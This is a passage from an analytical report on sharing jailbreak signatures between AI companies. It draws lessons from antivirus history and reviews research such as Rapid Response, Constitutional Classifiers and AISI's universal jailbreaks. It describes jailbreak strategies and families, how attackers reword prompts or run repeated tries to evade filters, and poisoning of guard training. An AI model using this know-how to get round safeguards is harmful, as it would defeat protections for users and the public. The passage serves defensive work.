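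NOVA, an open-source tool still in beta, tries to overcome this by combining three kinds of match in one rule. The security researcher Thomas Roccia built it and maintains it under the name fr0gger. As fr0gger, in *NOVA*, explains, a rule can contain keywords, descriptions for comparison by meaning, and questions for a language model. A last line states which combination counts as a match. A rule for the lighthouse paragraph might look like this:

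```
rule LighthouseParagraph
{
    keywords:
        $job = "lighthouse keeper"
    semantics:
        $ending = "asking who the murderer is in a novel" (0.6)
    llm:
        $check = "Does this prompt try to get a novel's ending revealed?" (0.7)
    condition:
        keywords.$job and (semantics.$ending or llm.$check)
}
```

The numbers in brackets are thresholds. As written, the rule misses the version about the miller because that version lacks the required keyword. Replacing "and" with "or" would catch it but also flag everyone who asks about lighthouse keepers. The last line therefore determines how broad the signature is, and a careless change to one word there can do more damage than a badly chosen threshold.

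The three kinds of match also differ greatly in speed. Nova Hunting, the project that now develops NOVA, puts a comparison by meaning at about 50 milliseconds and a language model's answer at 500 to 2,000. A sensible filter would run the keyword check first and the slower checks only when they could change the result.

### Embeddings

To make an embedding, Alder passes the paragraph through a model called an encoder, and the pool stores the resulting list of numbers. Birch encodes each incoming prompt, computes the cosine between the prompt's list and every stored list, and flags the prompt if any cosine is above the threshold.

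Small encoders make this practical. One popular free encoder is a download of about 90 megabytes, runs without a graphics processor and produces 384 numbers per text, according to whiteducksoftware's *Semantic Subscriptions*. At four bytes a number, each entry takes about 1.5 kilobytes, three times as much as the MinHash entry. In a large pool, a vector database can find the nearest entries without checking every one.

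Embeddings can match a prompt even after a thorough rewording, which defeats all the narrower fingerprints, and with a suitable encoder they can match a translation. In tests on small open models, Jaiswal and colleagues found that matching against stored embeddings let fewer attacks through than keyword filtering, but still let many through. A new attack based on a different idea may be far from every stored entry.

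Similar meaning does not imply similar intent. Prompts from a novelist drafting a story about a lonely lighthouse keeper, or from a teacher discussing the entry, may come close to it. Long prompts can also be missed, because the encoder turns the wrapper and the request into a single list of numbers, and the request can move that list away from the stored one. The security company ActiveFence stores embeddings of attack fragments. Its paper *SPIRE* describes a filter that combines exact matching of known fragments with a search for text of similar meaning.

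There is no standard threshold. *skill-veil-core 0.2.0*, a software library that reads NOVA rules, describes a cosine of 0.35 as balanced and 0.9 as strict. Whiteducksoftware's guide calls 0.4 to 0.6 moderate, so a balanced setting in one tool would be looser than a moderate one in the other. Cosines also depend on the encoder and the texts being compared. A one-line description and a long prompt will usually have a lower cosine than two versions of the same prompt. Pool members should treat a threshold supplied with an entry as a starting point and test it on their own traffic.

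### Which signatures work at another company

A signature is useful to Birch only if Birch can compute the same kind of thing from its own prompts. For most kinds, that means agreeing on some settings in advance:

| Signature | Size of one entry | What members must have in common |
|---|---:|---|
| Exact hash | 32 bytes | The hash function |
| Exact hash of normalised text | 32 bytes | The hash function and every cleaning step |
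| MinHash with 128 minima | 512 bytes | Cleaning steps, size of word group, the 128 hash functions |
| 64-bit SimHash | 8 bytes | How text becomes a vector, the 64 random vectors |
| Keyword rule | A few lines of text | A program that reads the rule format |
| Embedding of 384 numbers | 1.5 kilobytes | The encoder, down to the version |

Sharing hash functions is easy, since members can generate all 128 from the same short list of numbers. The encoder is the only serious obstacle in the table. Different encoders represent meaning differently, so an embedding, the list of numbers an encoder produces, is meaningless under another encoder. According to the documentation for Gravwell, a log-analysis program, embeddings from different models are not comparable, and those of different lengths cannot be scored against each other at all.

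A pool could require every member to run the same small encoder alongside its own filters, which would take little compute. Switching to a better encoder would be harder, because nobody can convert the old embeddings directly and someone would have to encode the original prompts again. If Alder sent only an embedding to keep the prompt private, only Alder could do this, and it may have deleted the prompt or left the pool. Every embedding in a pool would also need a label naming its encoder. Vigil, an open-source prompt scanner, comes with a shared set of jailbreak embeddings that has the encoder's name in its title, which OffSecML lists as "vigil-jailbreak-all-MiniLM-L6-v2".

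The descriptions in a NOVA rule avoid part of this problem because the rule contains them as plain text. Birch can encode "asking who the murderer is in a novel" with any encoder, but it would have to set the 0.6 threshold again. Birch can also reuse the rule's question for the language model, although two models may answer it differently. Sharing a description also requires a person to work out what the attack does, which isn't necessary for a fingerprint.

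Signatures that come from inside a model are the hardest to share. In *Jailbreaking Leaves a Trace*, Kadali and Papalexakis (2026) ran jailbreaks and harmless prompts through several open models and recorded the activations, which are the numbers that a model's layers compute while it reads a prompt. They stacked the activations from many prompts into a three-dimensional block and broke it down into a few recurring patterns, which a simple classifier could use to tell jailbreaks from harmless prompts. This approach is attractive because a reworded attack might still produce the same internal pattern.

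But the patterns describe the layers of one particular model. Kadali and Papalexakis reused patterns from one model on another, but the second was a version of the same Llama model without its safety training. Alder's and Birch's models would have different layers, and their lists of activations might differ in length. Alder would also be reluctant to reveal its model's internals. It could instead share the method, or the full jailbreak so that Birch could run it through its own model and extract its own patterns.

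### Existing tools for matching prompts

PromptIntel, a catalogue of hostile prompts that Roccia also developed, is the closest public equivalent to a shared signature database. Nova Hunting connects it to NOVA and to a public collection of detection rules. PromptIntel shares whole prompts as well as signatures. One record reproduced by dogesec, a maker of threat-intelligence tools, contains the full prompt, a NOVA rule for detecting it, the author, the date, the type of threat, the affected model, a severity rating and fingerprints of related malware.

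Other security tools can already import these records. Filigran offers a connector that turns each prompt into an indicator that looks for its exact text, and adds a second indicator for the NOVA rule if the record has one. Dogesec argues that the exact-text indicator is nearly useless because attackers can reword a prompt. It recommends that companies share the NOVA rule inside STIX, a standard format for exchanging threat information, and use NOVA to do the matching.

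Dogesec's example also shows how an automatic import can distort a record. The NOVA rule lists the prompt's severity as high, but the record containing the rule lists it as medium. Nobody had rated the entry, so its average rating was zero, and dogesec's conversion copies that average into the confidence field. A company receiving the result could easily mistake an unrated entry for one that reviewers distrusted.

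Agent Threat Rules, another open format with more than 400 rules, requires each rule to declare which input it inspects and to include test cases, according to Help Net Security's *Agent Threat Rules*. A shared database should probably also require test cases, so that Birch could check that a signature from Alder works on Birch's system before relying on it.

Rebuff, a tool designed to stop prompt injection, created signatures automatically. In prompt injection, hostile text gets an application to follow instructions that its owner did not give. Rebuff used keyword-style checks and a language model, and it also compared prompts with stored embeddings of earlier attacks. It placed a secret "canary" word in the application's instructions. If the word appeared in an answer, Rebuff treated the instructions as leaked and stored an embedding of the prompt responsible.

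This works because a leaked canary is easy to recognise. A jailbreak can produce dangerous advice without leaking anything, so an AI developer would need a classifier or a person to decide what belongs in the database. Rebuff's developers called it a prototype, and AppSec Santa, a site that reviews security software, reports that they archived the project in May 2025.

People outside the AI companies also have trouble getting real attack prompts. In SecurityBreak's *Why Prompts Are the New IOCs You Didn't See Coming!* (2025), Roccia complains that an Anthropic report on misuse of its Claude models described four cases without giving the prompts. Roccia used AI models to help guess the prompts, then wrote NOVA rules to match the guesses. Anthropic had the original prompts and could have written and tested rules against them.

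## Why changing malware defeated simple signatures, and what signatures still do

Antivirus firms have used signatures for more than thirty years, and malware writers learned early to change their files so that the signatures no longer matched. The firms added other ways of detecting malware but still rely on signatures for some of it.

### How a signature scanner works

A computer virus copies itself into other programs. The first viruses made identical copies, and *Computer Virus—Antivirus Coevolution* (Nachenberg, 1997) describes how antivirus firms recognised them. An analyst took each new virus apart and looked for a sequence of bytes that appeared in every copy of it and nowhere else. The firm added this sequence, called a signature, to its scanner, which searched every program on a customer's computer for it. Because the signature covers only a piece of the virus, it still matches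 when the virus infects a program that no analyst has seen, whereas an exact hash of a whole infected file would not.

By November 1996 there were more than 10,000 viruses for DOS, the main PC operating system of the time, and searching whole programs for even a few hundred signatures was slow. Most viruses were smaller than 4 kilobytes and sat at the beginning or end of the host program, so scanners could find nearly all of them by reading less than 8 kilobytes of each file.

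A signature also has to be long enough that it rarely matches harmless data by chance. There are about 4.3 billion possible four-byte sequences, so 18 gigabytes of random data should contain any given one about four times. The computer scientist Diomidis Spinellis warned in 2003 that a disk of that size full of music files would probably contain any four-byte signature. A ten-byte sequence would practically never appear in random data. But a harmless program can contain the same short routine as a virus, because programs are not random.

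### How malware lost its constant bytes

Virus writers first hid the body of the virus with encryption. Suppose the body is the word LAMP. One copy shifts every letter forward by one and stores MBNQ, while the next shifts them by two and stores NCOR. A scanner looking for LAMP finds neither. But a computer cannot run the scrambled version, so each copy also needs a short decryption routine. In these viruses, that routine never changed. Nachenberg reports that most such routines had at least 10 to 15 distinct bytes, which was usually enough for a signature. Short signatures caused more false alarms, so scanners also tried to decrypt the suspected virus and looked for a known body underneath.

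Polymorphic viruses changed the decryption routine too. Each carried a mutation engine, code that wrote a new routine for every copy, using different instructions to do the same job. According to Nachenberg, some engines could generate "billions of billions of billions" of routines, which left no fixed sequence to search for. At first, analysts wrote a separate detection program for each engine. That could take months, and the programs often flagged harmless files as infected.

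In the mid-1990s several firms found a better way to detect polymorphic viruses, which have to decrypt themselves before they can do anything. Their scanners ran each suspicious program in an emulator, a simulated computer where it could do no damage, waited for it to decrypt itself, and then searched the simulated memory. The decrypted body was identical in every copy, so one ordinary signature matched them all. The hard part was deciding how long to run each program. Five minutes would have been enough to catch almost every polymorphic virus, but customers would not have waited that long, and a scanner that stopped too soon could miss a virus that started slowly.

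Metamorphic viruses removed the constant body as well. They rewrite all of their code by adding, removing, reordering and replacing instructions, rather than encrypting the same code. Two copies may have no long sequence in common, even in memory, and only the program's behavior is sure to stay the same.

### What a new variant costs

To make a signature, an analyst has to obtain a sample, take it apart, choose bytes that identify it, test them on harmless programs and send customers an update. Once someone has written a mutation engine, it can produce another variant in a fraction of a second. A firm that writes one signature per variant will therefore always fall behind.

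Emulation changed this comparison. Nachenberg wrote that virus writers often spent weeks or months on an elaborate mutation engine, while an analyst with an emulator could add detection for the resulting virus in minutes or hours. One signature then covered every variant the engine could produce, so the writer had to change the body of the virus or find a way around the emulator. Some writers could do this, and Nachenberg warned that whole classes of polymorphic virus would escape emulation and might be no harder to write than the existing ones.

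How hard it is to make a new variant matters less than how hard it is to make one that the signature misses. The two are equally hard with an exact hash, because any change to the file produces a different hash. But a signature for the decrypted body will still match a billion new files if they all decrypt to that same body.

### What the theory proves

In the 1980s the computer scientist Fred Cohen proved that no program can correctly decide, for every program, whether it is a virus. If a perfect detector existed, a virus writer could build a program that runs the detector on itself, spreads if it is labeled harmless, and does nothing if it is labeled a virus. Either label would be wrong, so a perfect detector cannot exist.

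Cohen's second result bears more directly on signatures. According to *Metamorphism* (2026), he proved that no program can always decide whether one piece of code is an evolved form of another. Both proofs rely on the halting problem, the problem of telling whether an arbitrary program will ever stop, which Alan Turing had shown to be unsolvable in general. *Construction Theory, Self-Replication, and the Halting Problem* notes that Cohen's argument works equally well for any other behaviour a program might have.

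These proofs rule out a detector that always returns the correct answer. Real scanners miss some viruses, flag some harmless programs and stop after a time limit, so the proofs do not apply to them. The proofs also do not make exact copies hard to find, since a standard search algorithm can find a fixed signature of M bytes in a program of N bytes in at most N + M steps.

Recognising the variants of one known virus lies between these two cases. Spinellis proved that doing this reliably is NP-complete, even for a virus of limited length. That puts it in a large group of problems for which nobody knows a method that is fast in every case. The proof builds an imaginary virus around a logic puzzle: is there any choice of true and false that makes a given formula true? Spinellis's small example is "(x₀ or x₁) and not x₀". Each time the virus copies itself, it tries the next combination, and it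 switches on a flag if the formula comes out true:

| Copy | x₀ | x₁ | Formula | Flag |
|---:|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | false | false | false | off |
| 2 | true | false | false | off |
| 3 | false | true | true | on |
| 4 | true | true | false | on |

The flag is on at the end, so the puzzle has a solution. Suppose someone gives a detector the original virus and a final copy with the flag on, and asks whether the copy could descend from the original. The right answer also shows whether the puzzle has a solution. A detector that was always right and always fast could quickly determine this for every such puzzle, including those with 50 variables and more than a quadrillion combinations.

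Spinellis also explained why this need not worry antivirus firms much. A scanner could report any file that contains the virus's copying code, whatever the flag is set to. That check is fast because its running time grows in proportion to the file's length. It would wrongly report some copies that the virus could never have produced, but few users would want to keep those. Spinellis left open whether viruses might one day change so much that scanners would have to miss many of them or report many legitimate files.

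In *On the Infeasibility of Modeling Polymorphic Shellcode* (2007), Song, Locasto and colleagues tried to measure how much shellcode, the code attackers inject into a running program through a flaw, can vary. They concentrated on its decryption routine and generated 10,000 samples from each of six existing mutation engines. Some engines left the same bytes in every sample, which a signature could match, but those bytes differed from one engine to the next. The team then searched by computer for ten-byte sequences that modify the code around them, as a decryption routine does. After several weeks they had found about two million, and the search was still finding more.

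Song and colleagues concluded that signatures for 30-byte routines would have to cover on the order of 2²⁴⁰ possibilities. This is too pessimistic, because 2²⁴⁰ counts all possible 30-byte sequences, and most of those would not decrypt anything. The two million sequences were also simpler than complete decryption routines, as Song and colleagues acknowledge. Their better evidence is that the bytes in those sequences were spread almost evenly, which leaves little for a small set of signatures to match.

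Yet they did have a program that recognised all two million, by running each candidate in an emulator and checking whether the code modified itself. This worked because every version modified itself, even though the bytes could vary almost without limit. *Generic Detection of Code Injection Attacks* describes a detector that applies the same idea to network traffic and finds polymorphic shellcode without a signature for any particular attack.

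### How often the same file turns up again

An exact hash helps a second organisation only if that organisation receives the same file. Verizon (2015) measured how often this happened, using records of about 170 million malware events that four security firms had collected during 2014 from nearly 10,000 organisations. Depending on the source, between 70% and 90% of the malware samples appeared at only one organisation, so sharing their hashes would not have helped any of the others.

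The files differed far more than the programs behind them. Where the firms could identify the family (a group of variants of the same malware), 20 families made up about 70% of all malware activity. A signature for a family could therefore have detected much more malware than a signature for a single file.

The 70–90% figure also counts files, and most files may account for only a small share of attacks. Suppose 80 of 100 files reach one organisation each, and the other 20 reach 50 each. Then 80% of the files are unique to one organisation, but they account for only 80 of the 1,080 deliveries. If the first organisation to receive each file immediately shared the file's hash, the others could block 980 deliveries, or 91%.

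Real malware files do recur. *2016 Verizon Data Breach Investigations Report (DBIR)* (2016), by Unit 42, the research team of the security firm Palo Alto Networks, describes the data the team contributed to Verizon's next report, which covered 2.7 million different malware samples in 38 million network sessions. That is an average of 14 sessions per sample, though a few very common files could account for most of the repeats, and many repeats may have occurred inside a single organisation. Both datasets are about ten years old and include only malware that a security product detected.

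Signatures also have to arrive quickly. Verizon found that 95% of smartphone malware types appeared for less than a month during a six-month period, and four out of five lasted no longer than a week. A signature that took two weeks to reach other defenders would have been too late for most of these types.

### Malware that uses a language model to rewrite itself

Language models could make mutation engines much easier to obtain, because a model can rewrite a program on request. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2025) describes an early attempt at this, PROMPTFLUX, which Google identified in June 2025. The malware prompts Google's Gemini model for new code that antivirus software will not recognise, and one version requests a complete rewrite every hour. PROMPTFLUX was still unfinished. It could not yet break into a device or network, and in one version the writer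 had disabled the function that would install the new code.

Older mutation engines travel with the virus, but PROMPTFLUX depends on an outside service whose provider can cut off access. Google disabled the accounts and other resources connected with the malware. Each rewrite also had to preserve the key for that service and the logic for requesting the next rewrite, so a scanner could search for these constants unless the writer disguised them too. An attacker who ran a model on a private server would not depend on an outside provider, but defenders could then look for the server.

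By May 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) listed four malware families that used language models for disguise, and called such uses "often experimental". Two of the four, which Google linked to Russian operations against Ukrainian organisations, contained large amounts of harmless filler code. One of these checked the computer's daylight saving setting in 32 places. Such filler changes a file's hash, but that many repeated checks are also unusual enough to justify a signature of their own.

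Few of these programs seem to reach real victims. In *The State of AI-Enabled Malware August 2026*, McBroom (2026) analysed 405 malware samples that involved AI in some way, including some that only borrowed an AI product's name. Only 12 had appeared on computers that Palo Alto Networks protects. The company's products blocked every sample that tried to reach a customer, using the same behavioural checks that stop ordinary malware. These checks still work, McBroom argues, because AI changes how people write the code but leaves its behaviour much the same. However, Palo Alto Networks sells those products and could not count malware it failed to notice.

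Attackers have since automated more of their work. *Google issues warning on 'era of autonomous attacks'* (Matthews, 2026) reports that in November Google described a system that studies new software updates, works out which flaws they fix and attacks computers that lack the updates. John Hultquist, chief analyst of Google's threat intelligence group, said that attackers mostly still exploit known problems, but much faster and on a larger scale. If so, records of past attacks remain useful, but defenders have less time to act on them.

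### What antivirus firms added

Besides adding emulators, analysts began writing generic signatures, which describe features that a whole malware family shares, such as a few pieces of code with any content between them. A generic signature can match a variant that nobody has seen before, as long as the variant still has those features. As with signatures for prompts, looser signatures cause more false alarms.

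Behaviour monitoring tracks what a program does rather than checking the bytes in its file. A program that starts encrypting hundreds of documents a minute is probably ransomware, whatever its code looks like. The program must already be running, so it may do some damage before the monitor stops it. Firms reduce this risk by first running unknown files in a sandbox, a sealed-off test computer, but that delays the file's delivery.

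Reputation systems check how many computers have a file, when it first appeared and who published it. Constant mutation then works against the attacker, because a variant made for a single victim has no history, which a scanner can treat as suspicious. New software from a small company has no history either, so reputation works best combined with other evidence.

Many firms also use machine learning. They train a classifier on large collections of harmful and harmless files, and it scores a new file by its resemblance to each group. It can recognise variants without an analyst choosing the features. But because it learns from past malware, it has some of the same difficulty as a signature with really new malware.

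All of these methods need samples, and one company's customers will meet only some of the malware in circulation. VirusTotal, which Google owns, helps firms obtain the rest. Anyone can upload a file, and dozens of antivirus scanners check it. The uploader sees their verdicts, and security companies can obtain the file itself. A firm whose scanner missed the file can then run it in an emulator, write a family signature or add it to a classifier's training data, none of which it could do with only a hash.

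Open submission lets attackers upload new malware to see which scanners detect it, although this also gives the file to defenders. It also makes the collection a poor guide to what attackers use. About 97% of McBroom's samples of AI-enabled malware existed only on VirusTotal and in sandboxes, and most were demonstrations, security tests or submissions from researchers, so counting uploads would have greatly overestimated its use by attackers.

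### What signatures still do

Verizon concluded in 2015 that "signatures alone are dead", meaning that they were no longer enough by themselves. It noted in the same passage that antivirus products were still removing malware every day. Newer methods also continued to use signatures. The emulators of the 1990s contained a signature scanner, and they worked because they gave it something constant to match.

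Signatures are also still the fastest way to filter out known files. Running a program in an emulator or a sandbox can take seconds or minutes, so scanners save time by checking the file's hash first. This applies to AI-enabled malware too. Google's built-in protection for Android blocks known versions of PROMPTSPY, a malicious program that uses Gemini to operate a victim's phone.

Signatures also help identify malware. A behaviour monitor may show that a program is harmful but not which one it is, and Verizon noted that firms that detect malware by behaviour cannot always classify it precisely. A good signature identifies the malware's family, so the victim can look up how to remove it and what else it usually does, and investigators can connect attacks on different victims. The family alone does not identify the attacker, because criminals often use one another's tools.

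Signatures also force attackers to keep changing their malware, when they could otherwise send the same file to every victim for years. An attacker needs a mutation engine or a service that supplies new variants, and has to replace it when a security firm finds a feature that all the variants share. Skilled groups can do this, and language models may make it easier still. But some attackers, like people who paste jailbreaks they found online, only copy other people's tools and do not know how to change them. A simple signature may be enough to stop these attackers.

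## How far known jailbreaks help against new ones

An attacker who rewrites the lighthouse paragraph may get past any signature made from it, and an attacker with a new idea almost certainly will. A collection of past jailbreaks could still help against both if a classifier can learn from it to recognise later ones. Peng, Michael and colleagues ran the most direct test of this in *Rapid Response* (November 2024). Other researchers had publicly broken some of the best defences within hours of release, so the team, which included Anthropic researchers, proposed that developers instead watch for new jailbreaks and block each kind soon after seeing a few examples.

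### The Rapid Response experiment

The team ran each of six jailbreak families (PAIR, ReNeLLM, Skeleton Key, many-shot jailbreaking, Crescendo and Cipher) against 100 harmful requests to collect examples for the defences to learn from. They built two tests, each with a different 100 requests. One test used the same kind of attack as the examples, and the other used a variant of each family that was not among the examples.

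The targets were GPT-4o and two small open models, Llama-3-Instruct-8B and Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2. Llama Guard 2, a prompt classifier, protected all three. The attack success rate is the share of attacks that a larger Llama model judged to have produced a harmful answer. To measure side effects, the team also sent harmless prompts from WildChat, a public collection of real ChatGPT queries, and counted the refusals.

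One example per family is very little to train a classifier on, so the team had another language model write more. This model read one jailbreak, summarised its strategy, and wrote a new prompt that used the same strategy for a different harmful request. It made 1,000 attempts per family. Given the lighthouse paragraph, it might summarise the strategy as using a character's life story to distract from the question at the end, then write a paragraph about a retired postman that ends with the question of who stole the necklace. A thousand such paragraphs would share few phrases, so a classifier trained on them would have to rely on their common structure.

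Many of the variants were faulty, including one that should have asked for a bomb but instead asked for a household device to warn the neighbours of an emergency. The variants still helped a lot. When the team retrained Llama Guard on the original examples alone, repeated to fill the same amount of training data, the average attack success rate across both tests was 12%, compared with about 1.3% with the full set of variants. Using a better model to write the variants mattered less. Going from the weakest model to the strongest cut attack success against the retrained guard by roughly 40% and hardly helped the other defences.

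### Five defences compared

The team gave the same examples and variants to five defences:

| Defence | How it uses them | On unseen variants |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned guard | Retrains Llama Guard on them and an equal number of harmless prompts | Best of the five |
| Written patterns | Claude 3.5 Sonnet writes a regular expression for each, and any match blocks the prompt | Much weaker than on familiar attacks |
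| Embedding classifier | A simple classifier learns to separate their embeddings from those of harmless prompts | Much weaker than on familiar attacks |
| Lookup | The guard sees the five stored attacks closest in meaning to each new prompt | Lost less than patterns or embeddings |
| Added reminder | Claude writes a short text about the model's principles to append to similar prompts | Sometimes better than on familiar attacks |

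With one example per family, the fine-tuned guard cut attack success by 99.6% on the same kind of attack and by 93.6% on unseen variants. Of every 1,000 attacks that would have worked before, about 4 still worked if they were the same kind and about 64 if they were unseen variants, which is about 16 times as many.

Written patterns did surprisingly well on familiar attacks, cutting their success more than 15-fold from a single example of each. But the patterns and the embedding classifier both lost much more of their effectiveness than the guard did when the attack changed. The patterns and the classifier are the defences in the experiment most like the signatures a pool could distribute. The classifier had an advantage over a plain list of stored embeddings, because it also learned from 6,000 harmless prompts. Exact hashes of whole prompts would have done far worse than either defence, since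 every test request was new.

The lookup defence is a useful hybrid. It needs a store of full prompts, but a new entry takes effect as soon as someone adds it, without retraining.

All five defences made the models refuse more harmless prompts, though Peng and colleagues considered the increase acceptable. It was smallest for the fine-tuned guard, whose threshold they had set to keep refusals at the old level. They also noted that the guard was trained on WildChat prompts and then tested on WildChat, which probably made its results better than they would be on another company's traffic.

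A more serious weakness is that the team generated the attacks in advance, so no attacker studied the new guard and adjusted to it. Peng and colleagues warned that someone who knew the method might design attacks around it, and *Rapid Poison* (Huang, Chang and colleagues, 2026) has since shown that doctored jailbreaks can corrupt this kind of training. Six families are also a small sample. In *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards* (2026), one guard let through 3% of one automated attack, which typically made 720 tries per request, and about 19% of another, which typically made only 24.

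### Later attacks by the same people

Anthropic has since adopted the method for its deployed safeguards, according to Huang and colleagues. Its May 2025 safeguards report describes a test on about 16,000 prompts written by paid testers who had tried to break an earlier system. Anthropic split the prompts by date, generated variants of the earlier half, and trained a classifier on the variants. On the later half, the attack success rate fell from 11% to 0.53%.

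This is better evidence than a test on attacks that researchers varied themselves, because the prompts in the second half actually came after those in the first. But testers tend to build on attacks that nearly worked, so the second half may contain many refinements of earlier attacks. The result is therefore most convincing for new versions of known jailbreaks that appear soon afterward.

Anthropic needed 30 to 40 minutes to make a new classifier and another one or two hours to evaluate it, but deploying it could take days. The new classifier also raised false positives on one set of advanced biology questions from 17.9% to 21.5%. Anthropic thought that adding harmless biology to the training data would probably fix this. It also expected that retraining would not stop some future attacks, and allowed weeks or months to develop new defences against those.

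### Types of jailbreak held out of training

Hawkins, Pramar and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Learning for Detection and Analysis of Novel LLM Jailbreaks*, tested a larger difference between known and new jailbreaks. They collected about 1,500 jailbreaks and nearly 14,000 ordinary prompts, and sorted the jailbreaks by the kind of persuasion they use. They then removed one type, trained a classifier on the rest and tested it on the removed type.

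The classifier caught between 92% and 100% of jailbreaks of a type left out of its training data, compared with about 98% when it was trained on every type. Three of the five types tested are similar in that they tell the model it has special powers or permissions. When one of these was left out, the classifier could still learn from the other two, and it caught 96% to 100% of the jailbreaks of the missing type. It did worst on prompts that make a moral argument for breaking the rules, which resemble the other types least.

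These figures probably overstate the classifier's performance. The team labelled only some of the jailbreaks by hand, including just ten moral arguments, and sorted the rest with other classifiers that were a little over 80% accurate. Some examples of the "unseen" type therefore probably stayed in the training data. The prompts also came from public collections in English, and many used the same telltale words, such as "OpenAI" and "ethical". A method that did little more than count words caught about 96% of known types, but a careful attacker could avoid those words.

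False positives are a problem too. The classifier's scores on known types imply that it wrongly flagged roughly 1.5% of ordinary prompts. At that rate, Birch's million harmless prompts a day would produce about 15,000 false alarms.

Hawkins and colleagues also trained simple classifiers on a language model's embeddings, which caught 73% to 81% of known types. Retraining the whole model raised this to 98%. In Rapid Response, retraining a guard also worked better than classifying fixed embeddings.

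### The January 2026 result and later jailbreaks

A classifier can also learn to recognise harmful content, which stays the same when an attacker finds a new way to disguise a request. Anthropic trained the classifiers in *Constitutional Classifiers++* on synthetic conversations based on written rules about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The final version reads the model's internal activations on every exchange and sends the suspicious ones, about 5.5% of traffic, to a stronger classifier. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that this adds about 1% more computation.

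Paid testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on this version and made about 198,000 attempts. Cunningham and colleagues report that the testers found one serious vulnerability, which took 30 hours, and no universal jailbreak. To count as universal, a jailbreak had to get answers to all eight weapons questions, each with at least half the detail that an unprotected model would give.

This was the strongest published result of its kind at the time, but it depended on who was testing. Testers in the same programme had also failed to find a universal jailbreak for the previous version, but outside experts found several using automated tools and a lot of effort. In February 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) announced an automated technique that produces universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. In April AISI jailbroke GPT-5.5 in six hours, and CNAS reports that it then jailbroke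 Fable 5 for single replies within hours and for longer tasks within days. Anthropic maintained at the end of June that nobody had found a universal jailbreak for Fable 5.

OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.6 (2026) reports that AISI found universal jailbreaks for hacking tasks in every round of testing, often within hours. OpenAI worked to block each one AISI reported, but AISI still expected further testing to find similar ones. AISI had help that ordinary attackers lack, including the exact wording of OpenAI's policy and immediate feedback from its classifiers. OpenAI had more success with one attack from its own testing, which worked on 10% of a set of hacking tasks at first and on none after OpenAI strengthened the safeguards.

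AISI's success is consistent with the 93.6% in Rapid Response. If 64 out of 1,000 modified attacks still get through, an attacker who tries 11 different ones has about an even chance of succeeding at least once. After 50 attempts, the chance is about 96%. This assumes that the attempts are independent, and an attacker who learns from each failure might need fewer. A filter that blocks nearly all variants can therefore still fail against one persistent attacker, unless somebody notices the failed attempts and intervenes.

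Better defences do make that person work harder. The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* says that the time AISI needed to find a universal jailbreak rose about 40-fold between model generations, from minutes to several hours. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* reports that testers found no universal jailbreak for Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol below an estimated cost of $14,000.

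### Jailbreaks compared with malware

A jailbreak is easier to vary than a virus. One wrong instruction can make an altered virus crash, but rewording a prompt carries no such risk, and a language model can do it in seconds. Peng and colleagues produced thousands of variants with a freely available model, and an attacker could do the same.

Jailbreaks can also spread the harm over a long conversation in which each message looks innocent. A fingerprint of any one message would record something harmless and might flag many honest users, but a classifier can evaluate the whole conversation. For Crescendo attacks, which unfold over several messages, Peng and colleagues used their model to generate variants of whole conversations to train the guard.

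Disguising a jailbreak, however, often makes the answers worse, whereas a mutated virus does exactly what the original did. Cunningham and colleagues found that Claude Opus 4 correctly answered 74.2% of a set of hard science questions without a jailbreak, but only 49% with one jailbreak and 32.3% with another. That would seriously handicap an attacker who needs reliable chemistry. Not every jailbreak has this effect. OpenAI found that GPT-5.6 Sol, with its blocking switched off, solved 83.0% of the hacking tasks under its strongest jailbreak and 83.6% without it.

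Antivirus firms caught polymorphic viruses by letting them decrypt themselves in an emulator. A developer that runs a model on its own computers can do something similar, because the model's answer often reveals what a disguised prompt was asking for. Cunningham and colleagues found that many disguised requests became easier to detect once the model started to reply. Some attackers disguise the answer as well, so newer classifiers read it together with the prompt.

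The owner of a hosted model has other advantages that antivirus firms lacked. An antivirus firm had to obtain a sample of each new virus, often after it had infected someone's computer. Alder receives every prompt sent to its assistant, including the failed attempts that come before a successful one. It can search these for early versions of an attack if it keeps its logs and something flags the relevant ones.

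Alder can also update its filter for everyone at once. An antivirus firm had to send new signatures to every customer's computer, and some customers installed them late. Anthropic can change a classifier on its own servers without users installing anything. In 2025 Anthropic expected that quick fixes and the difficulty of finding new jailbreaks would leave an effective public jailbreak for weapons questions available on at most one day in every five to ten. The private jailbreaks that AISI found do not refute this forecast, which covered only public ones.

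A virus writer can buy an antivirus product and test new variants against it as often as necessary without the firm finding out. Someone attacking a hosted model has to send each attempt to the company that is trying to block it. OpenAI reviews accounts that reach set risk levels and may restrict, suspend or ban them. Companies that build products on OpenAI's models can give each user an identifier, which lets OpenAI act against one person without cutting off the whole product. An attacker who needs 50 tries may therefore lose the account before finding one that works. Opening another account takes extra effort, and the two may be linked if they use the same stolen card or network address.

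The attacker also never receives a copy of the filter. Keeping it secret makes attacks slower without preventing them, as AISI's results show.

None of these advantages applies when people download a model and run it on their own computers. The developer sees no prompts, cannot force an update and has no accounts to ban. Anyone who can modify the software can remove the filter. A shared database of jailbreaks would protect these models much less, although their developers could use it to train the next version to refuse them.

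### What Alder should share

The evidence favours sharing full examples of jailbreaks when attackers vary them. The defence that coped best with unseen variants used a jailbreak's text to generate similar ones, which can't be done from a hash. An embedding is not enough either, because the fine-tuned guard learned from the words themselves. This supports Barton-Cooper and Gleave's claim that a few examples can block a whole class of jailbreaks, if "block" means stopping most attempts.

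Birch would also have to train its own classifier on those examples. If Alder's classifier reads activations, Alder could not just give it to Birch, which is why OpenAI trains such classifiers separately for each of its own models.

Full examples are also useful for testing. OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* describes checking the new model against jailbreaks from earlier testing periods and new automated attacks. With the lighthouse paragraph, Birch could find out in a few minutes whether its assistant has the same weakness, and check again after each update. A fingerprint would only let Birch detect when one of its users had sent something similar.

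Alder might get some of the same benefit more safely by sending Birch only a summary of how each jailbreak works, from which Birch could generate examples. The model that wrote the variants in Rapid Response began by writing such a summary. Peng and colleagues did not test sharing the summary alone, and a good enough summary could be nearly as useful to a thief as the jailbreak itself.

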